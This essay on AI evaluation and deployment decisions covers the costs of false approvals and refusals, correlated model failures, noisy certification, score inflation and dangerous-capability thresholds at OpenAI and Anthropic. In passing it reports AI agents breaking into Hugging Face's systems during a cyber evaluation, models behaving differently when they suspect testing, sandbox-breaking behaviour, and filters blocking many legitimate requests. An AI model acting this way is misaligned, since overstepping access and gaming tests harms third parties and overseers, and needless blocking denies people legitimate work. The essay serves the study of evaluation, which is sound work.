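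Raising or lowering users' trust across the board tends to reduce one kind of error and increase another. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that users with high trust were more likely to rely on AI advice when they should not, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 across tasks. Users with low trust were more likely to ignore advice they should have taken, with correlations of −0.74 to −0.90. These figures compare groups of interactions at each level of trust, so they overstate how well trust predicts any one decision. A general warning could stop some users from following bad advice but lead others to reject good advice. To reduce both errors, users need to know which cases the system handles well.

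## What wrong approvals and wrong refusals cost

Whether it is worse to trust a system too much or too little depends on the losses each mistake causes. A simple decision model expresses both losses in the same units and shows when an inflated score leads to the wrong deployment scope.

### When unsupervised use pays

Suppose each success brings a benefit B, each failure causes a loss L, and the system succeeds with probability p. Without supervision, the average value of a task is

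pB − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p is greater than

L/(B + L)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the system has to succeed more than half the time to do more good than harm. If a failure does nine times as much harm, the system has to succeed more than 90% of the time, and if it does 99 times as much, more than 99%. A 95% success rate is enough in the second case but far too low in the third, so a test alone can't determine how competent a system must be.

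The formula compares unsupervised use with not using the system at all, but most deployers can also pay people to review its work. Let c be the cost of reviewing one task and s the share of failures that reviewers catch. If a caught failure is worth nothing, the average value of a reviewed task is

pB − (1 − p)(1 − s)L − c

In this example, B = 1, L = 9, the review cost is 0.5, and reviewers catch 80% of failures. The system's reported success rate is 94%, but its true rate is 88%.

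| Success rate | Value per task, unsupervised | Value per task, reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 94% (reported) | 0.40 | 0.332 |
| 88% (true) | −0.20 | 0.164 |

A deployer who believes the report drops the review and expects to gain 0.40 per task, but loses 0.20 instead. The deployer could have gained 0.164 by keeping the review, so the inflated score leaves them 0.364 per task worse off.

Review is worth its cost when the failures it catches would have cost more, which is true when p is below 1 − c/(sL). In the example, the deployer should not use the system if p is below 82.1%, should use it with review if p is between 82.1% and 93.1%, and should use it without review if p is above 93.1%. Reporting a score of 92% instead of the true 88% would have done no harm, because both fall in the middle range.

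### The cost of a false refusal

Now suppose the system's true success rate is 94%, but faulty tests put it at 88%. The deployer keeps a review it does not need and gains 0.332 per task instead of 0.40, a loss of 0.068. The score is wrong by six points in both examples, but the loss from the false approval is more than five times as large. The loss depends on how far the true rate is from the 93.1% threshold, and 88% is much further from it than 94%.

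A wrong refusal can also lose more than a wrong approval. Keeping a system with a true rate of 99% under review would waste 0.428 per task. Rejecting the 94% system altogether, perhaps after a badly broken test scored it at 80%, would forgo the full 0.40.

Deployers are also less likely to discover a false refusal than a false approval, because they can observe the failures of a system working unsupervised but have no record of the work a rejected system would have done well. Utah's pilot could detect both kinds of error because physicians reviewed every case at first. In the first five months, physicians disagreed with a recommendation to renew in about 6% of all cases and judged an escalation overly cautious in about 9%. These percentages do not account for severity, so they do not show which kind of error did more harm.

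### Reviewing some of the work

The value of review depends heavily on how many failures the reviewers catch. If they caught only half of the failures in the example, the deployer would lose 0.16 per task from reviewed use at a true rate of 88%, and would do better without the system. This can happen when reviewers approve work without reading it.

Reviewers can also "correct" work that was right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends measuring this error along with the share of the system's mistakes that reviewers accept. It proposes processing the system's output automatically when its confidence is above a set level and sending the rest to a person. The deployer chooses that level on one set of documents, within limits on errors and reviewers' caseload, and then checks it on a separate set. If no level meets all the limits, the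 system does not qualify for automatic processing, and the deployer must not relax the level after seeing the errors. The proposal is theoretical and does not include a trial with human reviewers.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) gives a formula for the gain from automating part of the work, compared with reviewing every payment:

gain = c(N − H) − ηV₁ + (1 − η)V₂ − γV₃

Here N is the number of payments, H the number that people still review, c the cost of a review and η the share of fraud that reviewers catch. V₁ is the value of the fraud the system approves, V₂ the value of the fraud it blocks, V₃ the value of the legitimate payments it blocks, and γ the cost per dollar of blocking those legitimate payments.

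For example, a bank might let an AI system decide 800 of its 1,000 payments without human review. The system approves $5,000 of fraud, of which reviewers would have caught 80%, or $4,000. It blocks $3,000 of fraud, of which reviewers would have missed $600. It also blocks $2,000 of legitimate payments, which costs the bank 10% of their value, or $200. The bank is $3,600 worse off before counting what it saves on reviews, so automation saves money only if each review costs more than $4.50. The formula leaves out legitimate payments that reviewers would have blocked by mistake, which may bias it towards human review.

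The largest savings often come from removing people, which makes an inflated score especially tempting to believe. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which modeled the economics of AI in computer security teams, found that only near-autonomous use could cover high investment costs and remain profitable in the worst tenth of outcomes. Such use also required a model accurate enough to run without full human re-checking. Buyers could not identify those models by price, which was almost unrelated to accuracy among the models surveyed (a rank correlation of 0.04).

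### Uncertainty about a system's aims

The calculation so far treats every failure as a mistake, but a system may also understand a case correctly and choose something its user would not want. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a preprint by Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), models the decision to delegate when the user is unsure about both the agent's aims and its accuracy. It adds a third factor, "reach", the range of options open to the agent.

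In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it gives her 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it. Bob can first look into another box and rule out one of the three values. If he shared Alice's aims, he would get her 2.33 on average, and she should delegate. But Bob values every payoff either 4 points more or 3 points less than Alice does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a box she would want closed or leaves closed a box she would want opened. Across the 12 equally likely cases, he gets her 1.92 on average, slightly less than the 2 she gets on her own, because his different aims lose her more than his knowledge gains her. The preprint gives Bob a lower score because its total omits two of the gains, but it also concludes that Alice should not delegate.

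Herrmann and colleagues prove that Alice should let Bob make every possible decision only if, once she knows his beliefs and aims, she would agree with his preferences between options. Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify, because Bob only has to do better than she would on the cases likely to come up. This result supports granting deployment scope task by task. A capability score covers only part of what the user needs to know, since an accurate agent can still be a bad choice if its aims differ from the user's or it has dangerous options. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties consistently maximise expected value, though they acknowledge that this is rarely true of people or AI systems.

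### Who bears the cost

The developer, the deployer, the user and people outside the transaction each bear different costs:

| | False approval | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Legal claims and a damaged reputation | Lost sales |
| **Deployer** | Repairs, compensation and lost customers | Needless review or slower work |
| **User** | Harm from bad results | Longer waits, higher prices or no access |
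| **Third party** | Harm from a system they did not choose | Loss of indirect benefits |

This division can lead to a bad decision even when the score is accurate. In the worked example, suppose each failure causes a loss of 3 to the deployer and 6 to its patients. If the deployer counts only its own losses, review stops being worthwhile at a success rate of 79.2% instead of 93.1%. Even if it knows that the true rate is 88%, it will drop the review, because it gains 0.52 per task without review and only 0.308 with it. Without review, its patients lose 0.72 per task. Making the deployer pay for the harm would solve this problem, but a better test would not.

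By contrast, a regulator who takes the blame for injuries but not for long waits has a reason to refuse too often.

### Why copies of one model fail together

When many organisations use the same model, one wrong approval can affect all of them. As calculated earlier, a system with a true pass rate of 86% has about a 16% chance of scoring at least 90% on a test of 100 tasks. If 100 hospitals each test a different system of this quality on separate tasks, about 16 will approve an unfit one. If all 100 rely on one published score for the same system, there is a 16% chance that they all approve it; otherwise, none do.

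The average number of false approvals is 16 in both cases, so the expected harm is also the same if the harms simply add up. Shared failure is worse when people depend on having alternatives. For example, five lenders might each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject only 1 good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model in the same way, all five reject 1 in 10, and these people cannot get a loan by applying elsewhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) warns that such harm can fall on the same people repeatedly.

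*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises a 2021 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which institutions that share a model make perfectly correlated errors. Perfect correlation is an upper limit for current AI agents, whose results vary between runs and between harnesses.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Majority voting among five programs gave less than half the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed. Buying from several companies may not help either. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies made more closely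 correlated errors than two weak models from the same company.

The size of the problem depends partly on how researchers define independence. All models tend to miss hard questions, so some of their agreement reflects the questions rather than similarity between the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement depend on the choice of baseline, models and questions. Shared failures harm a deployer whatever their cause, so the raw rate at which systems fail together matters more to the deployer than the excess agreement.

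Correlated errors also weaken review by another AI model. A reviewer that catches 80% of failures in general may catch only half of those made by a model with the same blind spots. In the worked example, that drop makes reviewed use unprofitable.

### Markets with noisy certificates

Certification is meant to save each buyer from testing every product, but a certifier can make the same two mistakes as a buyer. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a preprint on access rules for AI agents, models a certifier that measures an agent's risk with some random error. An agent is very likely to pass only if its true risk is well below the official limit. Some unsafe agents will still pass, and some safe ones will fail. The preprint recommends monitoring, liability and suspension for the first group, and appeals and retesting for the second.

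Sellers may not want a more accurate certifier. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025), an unreviewed preprint that is not about AI, models two sellers who each know the quality of their own product. Each can pay for a certificate and decide whether to show it. With probability α, the certificate states the true quality. Otherwise, it states a quality drawn at random from those in the market. The sellers then compete on price, and the one whose product looks better earns the difference between what buyers would pay for the two products. If the products look the same, competition drives both sellers' profits to zero.

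Noise makes certificates less informative, which lowers profits because buyers will pay a smaller premium for a certified product. But it can also raise profits by making two equally good products look different, which lets one seller charge more.

In Shapiro and Vu's main example, two-thirds of products are worth 3 to buyers and the rest are worth 1, and only sellers with good products seek certificates. With accurate certificates, each seller earns 0.444 on average before paying the fee. With certificates that are 80% accurate, this falls to 0.415 if buyers care only about average quality, but rises to 0.464 if buyers also dislike getting less than they expected, because an uncertified product then seems like a gamble.

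Shapiro and Vu also ran an experiment with 152 students in Vietnam, who played buyers and sellers for money. When product quality ranged from 50 to 100, sellers' average profit was 42.6 with accurate certificates and 44.8 with noisy ones. When quality ranged only from 80 to 100, the average profits were 45.8 and 64.1. Buyers earned significantly more with accurate certificates. Buyers and sellers together were worse off with noisy certification than with none. Accurate certification improved the match between buyers and products, but the fees cancelled out the gain.

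Sellers with noisy certificates bought fewer of them and so paid less in fees, but this does not fully explain their advantage. When qualities were close, they also earned more before fees. If the result carries over to AI, developers of closely matched models would have little commercial reason to ask for more precise tests. The stakes were small, however, and the buyers were students rather than organisations that can run their own trials.

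### A market stuck on low quality

Certificates can also fail when they are accurate. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint that is also not peer-reviewed, model two AI companies that each choose between a cheap model and a more reliable one. The reliable model saves its users v in errors, but it costs more to run, responds more slowly and takes a fixed investment to develop. Its developer can buy a truthful certificate, but only a share λ of users understand it, and the others give the product no credit for reliability. If slowness reduces the model's value to users by ℓ, the reliable model's true advantage is v − ℓ, but buyers on average perceive an advantage of only λv − ℓ.

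Suppose reliability is worth 2 to each user, the reliable model's slowness reduces its value to them by 0.2, the model costs 0.3 more per user to run, and the developer cannot raise the share of users who understand certificates. Each user served by the reliable model adds a net gain of 1.5. If only a quarter of users understand the certificate, buyers on average value reliability at 0.5, which exactly offsets the slowness and the extra running cost. A company that developed the reliable model would still sell to half the market and earn nothing extra to recover its investment. So neither company develops it, even though serving half the market with it would produce a total gain of 0.75 before the fixed investment. Zhang and colleagues call this a "quality trap".

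Clearer certificates would help by raising λ. In the example, if everyone understood them and users' brand preferences had a strength of 1, a company would be willing to invest up to 0.625. Liability works even if nobody reads the certificates, because it makes the unreliable model more expensive to sell. A minimum standard removes that model, but it forces both companies to pay for development and takes a cheap, fast tool away from people whose errors do little harm.

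The model contains no market data, and the users in it draw no conclusions from a missing certificate. If they assumed uncertified products were unreliable, the trap would be smaller. Large buyers can also escape it by testing products themselves.

### Can readers discount inflation?

One reply is that inflated scores do no harm if everyone knows about the inflation. If every developer's score is 6 points too high, a buyer can subtract 6 from the reported 94%, get 88% and keep the review.

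Jiang's (2025) lecture notes on financial reporting, *Module 4*, present a version of this argument based on a 1989 paper by Stein. A manager knows a firm's true value v and reports v + b, at a cost of ½cb². Investors know c, so they can work out that the manager's best choice is b = 1/c and subtract it to recover v. The manager still spends 1/(2c) on inflating the report, although it misleads nobody, and cannot stop because investors would subtract 1/c from an honest report too. Similarly, if every developer gains 5 points by tuning its model to a test, the ranking stays the same, but they have all paid for the tuning, and a newcomer that doesn't tune its model looks 5 points worse than it is.

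The argument fails when inflation differs between developers by amounts readers don't know. Suppose one system scores 95% with 8 points of inflation, and another scores 92% with 2. Subtracting the average inflation of 5 points from each score gives estimates of 90% and 87%, but the true rates are 87% and 90%. A buyer who relied on these estimates would choose the worse system and, with review, lose 0.084 per task.

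In a model by Fischer and Verrecchia, which Jiang also presents, investors react less strongly to a manager's report because they do not know how much the manager gains from a high one. The earlier adjustment for chance error also applies here, with the variance of inflation replacing that of chance error. If true quality and inflation vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 3 points, a reader should expect only half of any lead to be real. Jiang cites a study of US firms which found that investors responded more strongly to earnings reports when they knew more about managers' incentives. AI developers could give readers similar information by disclosing how many variants they tested and how they tuned them.

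Discounting also fails when several scores reach the maximum. If three systems have true pass rates of 90%, 95% and 99%, and inflation adds 10 points to each, all three will score 100%. Even a buyer who knows the exact inflation can conclude only that each true rate is at least 90%. In the worked example, only the first system needs review.

Higher stakes can make uneven score inflation worse. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model people who differ both in quality and in how easily they can game a measure. As the reward for a high score rises, the score reveals more about skill at gaming and less about quality. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) gives the example of websites, whose place in search results depends on both their relevance and their owners' efforts to raise their ranking.

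Test scores can become more informative when the stakes are higher. *Stakes and Signals* compared similar students in Brazil who took the same test either to assess their schools or to enter top universities. When university places were at stake, the gap between rich and poor students was wider, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing more, but the scores were also more informative about how students later did at university. Preparation may go along with qualities that matter later, so a buyer can't assume that effort spent on a test makes its results useless. The buyer would still need evidence that tuning a model for an AI benchmark also improves its work outside the benchmark.

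### Evidence on welfare losses

Few studies have measured people's losses from inaccurate AI certification. Shapiro and Vu measured such losses in a laboratory, but for imaginary products. The closest evidence involving AI is a preprint, *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026), which simulates a market with two sellers and an AI system that chooses subscriptions for a consumer.

Ning compared two ways of helping an AI buyer. The buyer chose a best offer 84.00% of the time with a calculator, but only 68.57% of the time when it instead received a verified total price for each offer. When the offers were fixed, consumers did better with the calculator. Ning then calculated what could happen if sellers chose their prices and descriptions based on how the buyer behaved. In the worst case for consumers, verified prices were better, with a gain of 53.06 units compared with 32.92 for the calculator.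 A few errors can cost consumers a lot if they occur at the prices that are most profitable for sellers.

The reversal is uncertain. When Ning fixed the sellers' strategies using 32 scenarios and tested them on 16 others, verified prices kept an advantage of 25.51 units, with a 95% interval from 10.69 to 42.08. When he recalculated the strategies for resampled sets of scenarios, the range was −13.32 to 33.77, so the advantage could disappear. The simulation also supplied verified prices for free, whereas a real certifier would have to pay to check them.

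## Evaluations meant to detect dangerous capability

Developers test models for hazardous abilities before release because the first failure of a model able to help someone build a weapon could be a disaster. They may not be able to withdraw the model in time, whereas a buyer who approves a weak system can usually withdraw it after the first failures. In these tests, developers therefore most need to avoid scores that are too low.

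### From a threat to a restriction

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure behind the leading developers' safety frameworks. Evaluators identify a way the model could cause harm, design "proxy" tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to perform them. If the model succeeds, the developer must act, for example by delaying release until it has addressed the risk.

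Evaluators can't lawfully or safely test whether a model helps people with little training make a known biological weapon by asking volunteers to make one. If experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops most people, evaluators can instead test how well novices carry out harmless laboratory procedures with the model's help. The developer might set the threshold at the level of an expert with a PhD, and treat lack of skill as still an obstacle while novices using the model stay well below that level.

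The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment, which can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. A threat simulation is more realistic but much more expensive, because participants rehearse much of an attack from start to finish. The cheapest method is to compare a new model with one that the developer has already assessed. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it used only automated tests to assess the biological risk of its small model Claude Haiku 5.5. It concluded that Haiku 5.5 falls below the threshold for novel weapons because more capable models also fall below it. If Anthropic is wrong about those models, its conclusion about Haiku 5.5 loses its main support.

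Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

### Why failing to find an ability is weak evidence

A model may fail a dangerous-capability test because the evaluators tested it badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

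Bayes' rule shows how much a clean result should reassure a developer. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous ability, and m the probability that the test misses an ability the model has. If the test never finds an ability that isn't there, then

probability of the ability after a clean result = πm/(πm + 1 − π)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and a test then fails to find it. The chance falls to 18% if the test misses the capability half the time, and to 4% if it misses it a tenth of the time. Better elicitation reduces the miss rate. Repeating a flawed test may not, because a model that lacks a necessary tool will fail every run for the same reason.

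The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to use a version of the model with fewer refusals, sometimes with extra training in the hazardous skill, and to match the effort a realistic attacker would make. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work for misuse in principle, since evaluators only have to outdo the attackers. Evaluators lose that advantage if an attacker steals the model or the developer lets anyone download it. For a model that acts on its own, evaluators would have to find everything it can do, and no known method can confirm that they have.

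A low success rate can also understate the risk when an attacker can keep trying. As calculated earlier, the true rate could still be about 3% after 100 trials without a success. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of producing at least one success. This matters most in fields such as hacking, where attempts take little effort and success is easy to recognise.

A safety margin allows for some of these errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems that the company's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. The 29-point gap looks large compared with ordinary sampling error, but it is smaller than the 66 points that the better harness added to GPT-4 Turbo's score. Developers therefore need to base the margin on how much elicitation has improved scores in the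 past. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests giving results an expiry date, because users often discover better techniques after a release.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The company says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

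### A laboratory trial too small to settle a threshold

Even a realistic experiment can be inconclusive. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial, with 153 participants, of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control group. If the groups were about the same size, four people with AI help and five without it completed all the tasks.

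With so few successes, the ratio between the two rates is very uncertain. The observed ratio is 0.79, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues also pooled results from the individual tasks, which gave them more successes, and estimated that AI help multiplied success by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

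If a developer's threshold is a doubling of novices' success rate, the trial can't show whether the models reached it. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% on the main outcome.

A larger trial would still differ from real life. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such studies give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. The existing trial tested models from mid-2025, so it provides little reassurance about those released since.

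### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era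 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as still preliminary.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen the answers in training, and the definition of Critical mainly concerns flaws that nobody has yet discovered. To address the first problem, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

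Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the experts tested something very close to the ability in the definition. But the definition requires success against "many" systems and the announcement describes only a few, so the conclusion also depends on OpenAI's judgement. Weaker evidence is easier to accept here than for a claim of safety, because a mistake would lead to unnecessary restrictions.

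OpenAI then planned to release Astra widely but to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and later open it to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI also relies on separate filters and account monitoring.

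### Claude Opus 5.5 and two biological thresholds

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that a model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

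Anthropic used a different burden of proof for each threshold. It has not shown that Opus 5.5 gives novices the help described in CB-1. On its Transparency Hub, it calls its treatment of earlier, similar models conservative, and says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold. For CB-2, Anthropic did not treat doubt as enough to count the model as crossing the threshold. It pointed to weaknesses that experts found when they tried to use the model for this kind of work. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice.

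The conclusion holds only if a team developing a new weapon would need the model to be good at these things. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail tests of generating ideas and still help in ways nobody tested. A team with its own ideas might mainly want faster analysis.

The wording of the threshold matters for the same reason. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but a model now meets it only if it could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that greatly speeds up a team of experts without replacing them could arguably meet the old wording and not the new one. In June, Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* described the negative CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 as "a much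 less clear judgment" than before. It also stated that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to have reached CB-2. But it notes that the verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts, with only three judging help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the test may have underestimated the model. These concerns also apply to Anthropic's case for Opus 5.5, which relies on comparing it with Mythos 5.1.

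The reviewers also found no sign that an outside organisation had checked the biological verdict. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release, but its tests covered AI research and were not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Anthropic reduced the harm a possible error could cause by not making every safeguard depend on whether a model had crossed the CB-2 threshold. Neither Opus 5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5.5 has crossed it, but Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 expanded safeguards that also restrict biology research with both beneficial and harmful uses. Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic considers much less capable in this area, has narrower safeguards.

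The same question came up in November with Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from a two-part exercise in which teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have put it above. Without a stated cutoff, each new model can do a little better than the last and still be judged below CB-2.

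### The assumptions behind a claim of safety

*Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what must be true before an evaluation that finds no dangerous capability can support a claim that an existing model is safe. The evaluators must have considered every relevant threat and elicited the model's abilities well enough, and a model that fails the proxy tasks must be unable to do the dangerous ones.

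Developers also want to know whether their next model will be dangerous. They look for precursors, which are milder abilities that they expect to appear first. The same assumptions then apply to future threats and to the tests for precursors, and Barnett and Thiergart add four more:

- A model cannot develop the dangerous ability without first developing the precursor.
- The gap between the two is long enough for tests to catch the precursor in time.
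- Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and methods as well as computing power.
- Their forecasts from this information are accurate.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports the use of precursors. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, about seven months before it declared that Astra had reached the higher level, Critical. Even so, OpenAI had to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. This one case does not show that the next gap will be as long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capability as models grow among the limitations of its assessment.

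The second paper warned that tests after training might come too late if a model could cause harm during development. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. Because the evaluation itself had proved dangerous, Astra's stricter controls also cover training and evaluation.

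Developers have made the most progress on eliciting capabilities that could be misused. Anthropic tests its models without the safeguards in its products, and for some evaluations it uses a version with less safety training. Reliance on proxy tasks is still a weakness, especially in biology, where a direct test like the one OpenAI ran on a browser would be unacceptable.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, with review by outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. Anthropic's risk report does some of this. Its section on misaligned models makes numbered claims, including that its threat modelling is sufficient, and then lists limitations. A halt rule would be much harder to satisfy, because no developer can prove that it has thought of every threat. A strict regulator could therefore stop all development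 of advanced models whatever the tests found. Few developers would accept that result, though Barnett and Thiergart might.

### Precaution and its cost to legitimate users

Developers have tended to restrict a model when they are unsure whether it has a dangerous capability. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards when it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for weapons risk, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

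As with human review, safeguards are worth having when the harm they prevent is greater than their cost. Let p now be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, D the expected harm from releasing such a model without safeguards, s the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C their cost to legitimate users. Restriction is worthwhile when

psD > C

If the harm would be 100 times the cost of restricting the model, and safeguards would prevent 80% of that harm, the developer should restrict the model whenever p, the probability that it has the dangerous ability, is above 1.25%. In the earlier example, p was still 4% even after the better test. A developer facing a possible catastrophe can therefore have good reason to restrict a model that probably lacks the ability.

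The rule depends on D, the size of the disaster, which nobody can measure well. Someone who assumes a large enough disaster can therefore justify any restriction. Even a correct threshold decision gives no protection if the developer fails to apply it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a gap of about 11 months in Anthropic's coverage.

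Most people a filter blocks are probably harmless, because few people want to build weapons. If 10 requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 9 of them but also blocks 1% of the rest, it will block about 10,000 legitimate requests along with those 9.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but tasks run through OpenAI's API will stop. Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

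In cybersecurity, restrictions can also leave people less safe. Help Net Security quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that his team had worked with Anthropic all year to make Firefox more secure, and that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws. A defender without access to such a model may leave open a flaw that an attacker later finds by other means, and C should include that loss.

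Developers can block fewer legitimate requests by making their filters more precise. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 then blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says its protection is just as strong. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary, but the drop in blocks alone does not show whether the filters now miss more of the dangerous requests.

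Both companies also check who the user is and offer wider access to vetted professionals, which helps a hospital laboratory or a security firm more than a student or an independent researcher. Professional standing does not prove good intentions, however. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development.

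## Designing an evaluation around the decision

An organisation that has to set a deployment scope can first list the scopes it might grant and set a standard for each, and only then choose the evaluation tasks and the rule for approval. People often start instead with an available benchmark and decide afterwards what its score justifies.

Official guidance now partly follows this order. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, its advice for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* begins with the reason for the evaluation, because that reason shapes every later choice.

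### Scopes and standards

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to summarise patient records. It might consider three scopes:

1. *Full review.* Doctors check every summary against the record before they use it.
2. *Routine cases.* The system files summaries of routine cases on its own, and doctors review a sample.
3. *All cases.* The system files every summary on its own, and doctors review a sample.

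Under full review, the hospital needs to know how well doctors and the system work together. In the other two scopes, most summaries go into the files unchecked, so the system's own error rate matters more. Similarly, Princeton University told NIST that a system with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

If a bad summary does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, the break-even formula from the discussion of costs gives 90% as a starting point for the standard. The International Network gives an example from hiring, where a firm has to decide whether it would rather miss strong candidates or let unqualified ones through.

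Some errors need their own limit. In a pass rate, a summary that omits a penicillin allergy counts the same as one that omits a childhood illness. The hospital could require a 90% pass rate and also set a maximum rate of dangerous omissions, although it would need thousands of tests to show that such omissions are very rare.

### Tasks from the intended use

The hospital can draw its tasks at random from its own recent records, including incomplete and badly scanned ones. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST's draft guidance calls for evaluators to document whether a benchmark directly measures what they care about or is only a proxy for it. For the hospital, a public reading test would be a proxy. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a US government plan to test AI tools "within real federal workflows"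 before agencies use them.

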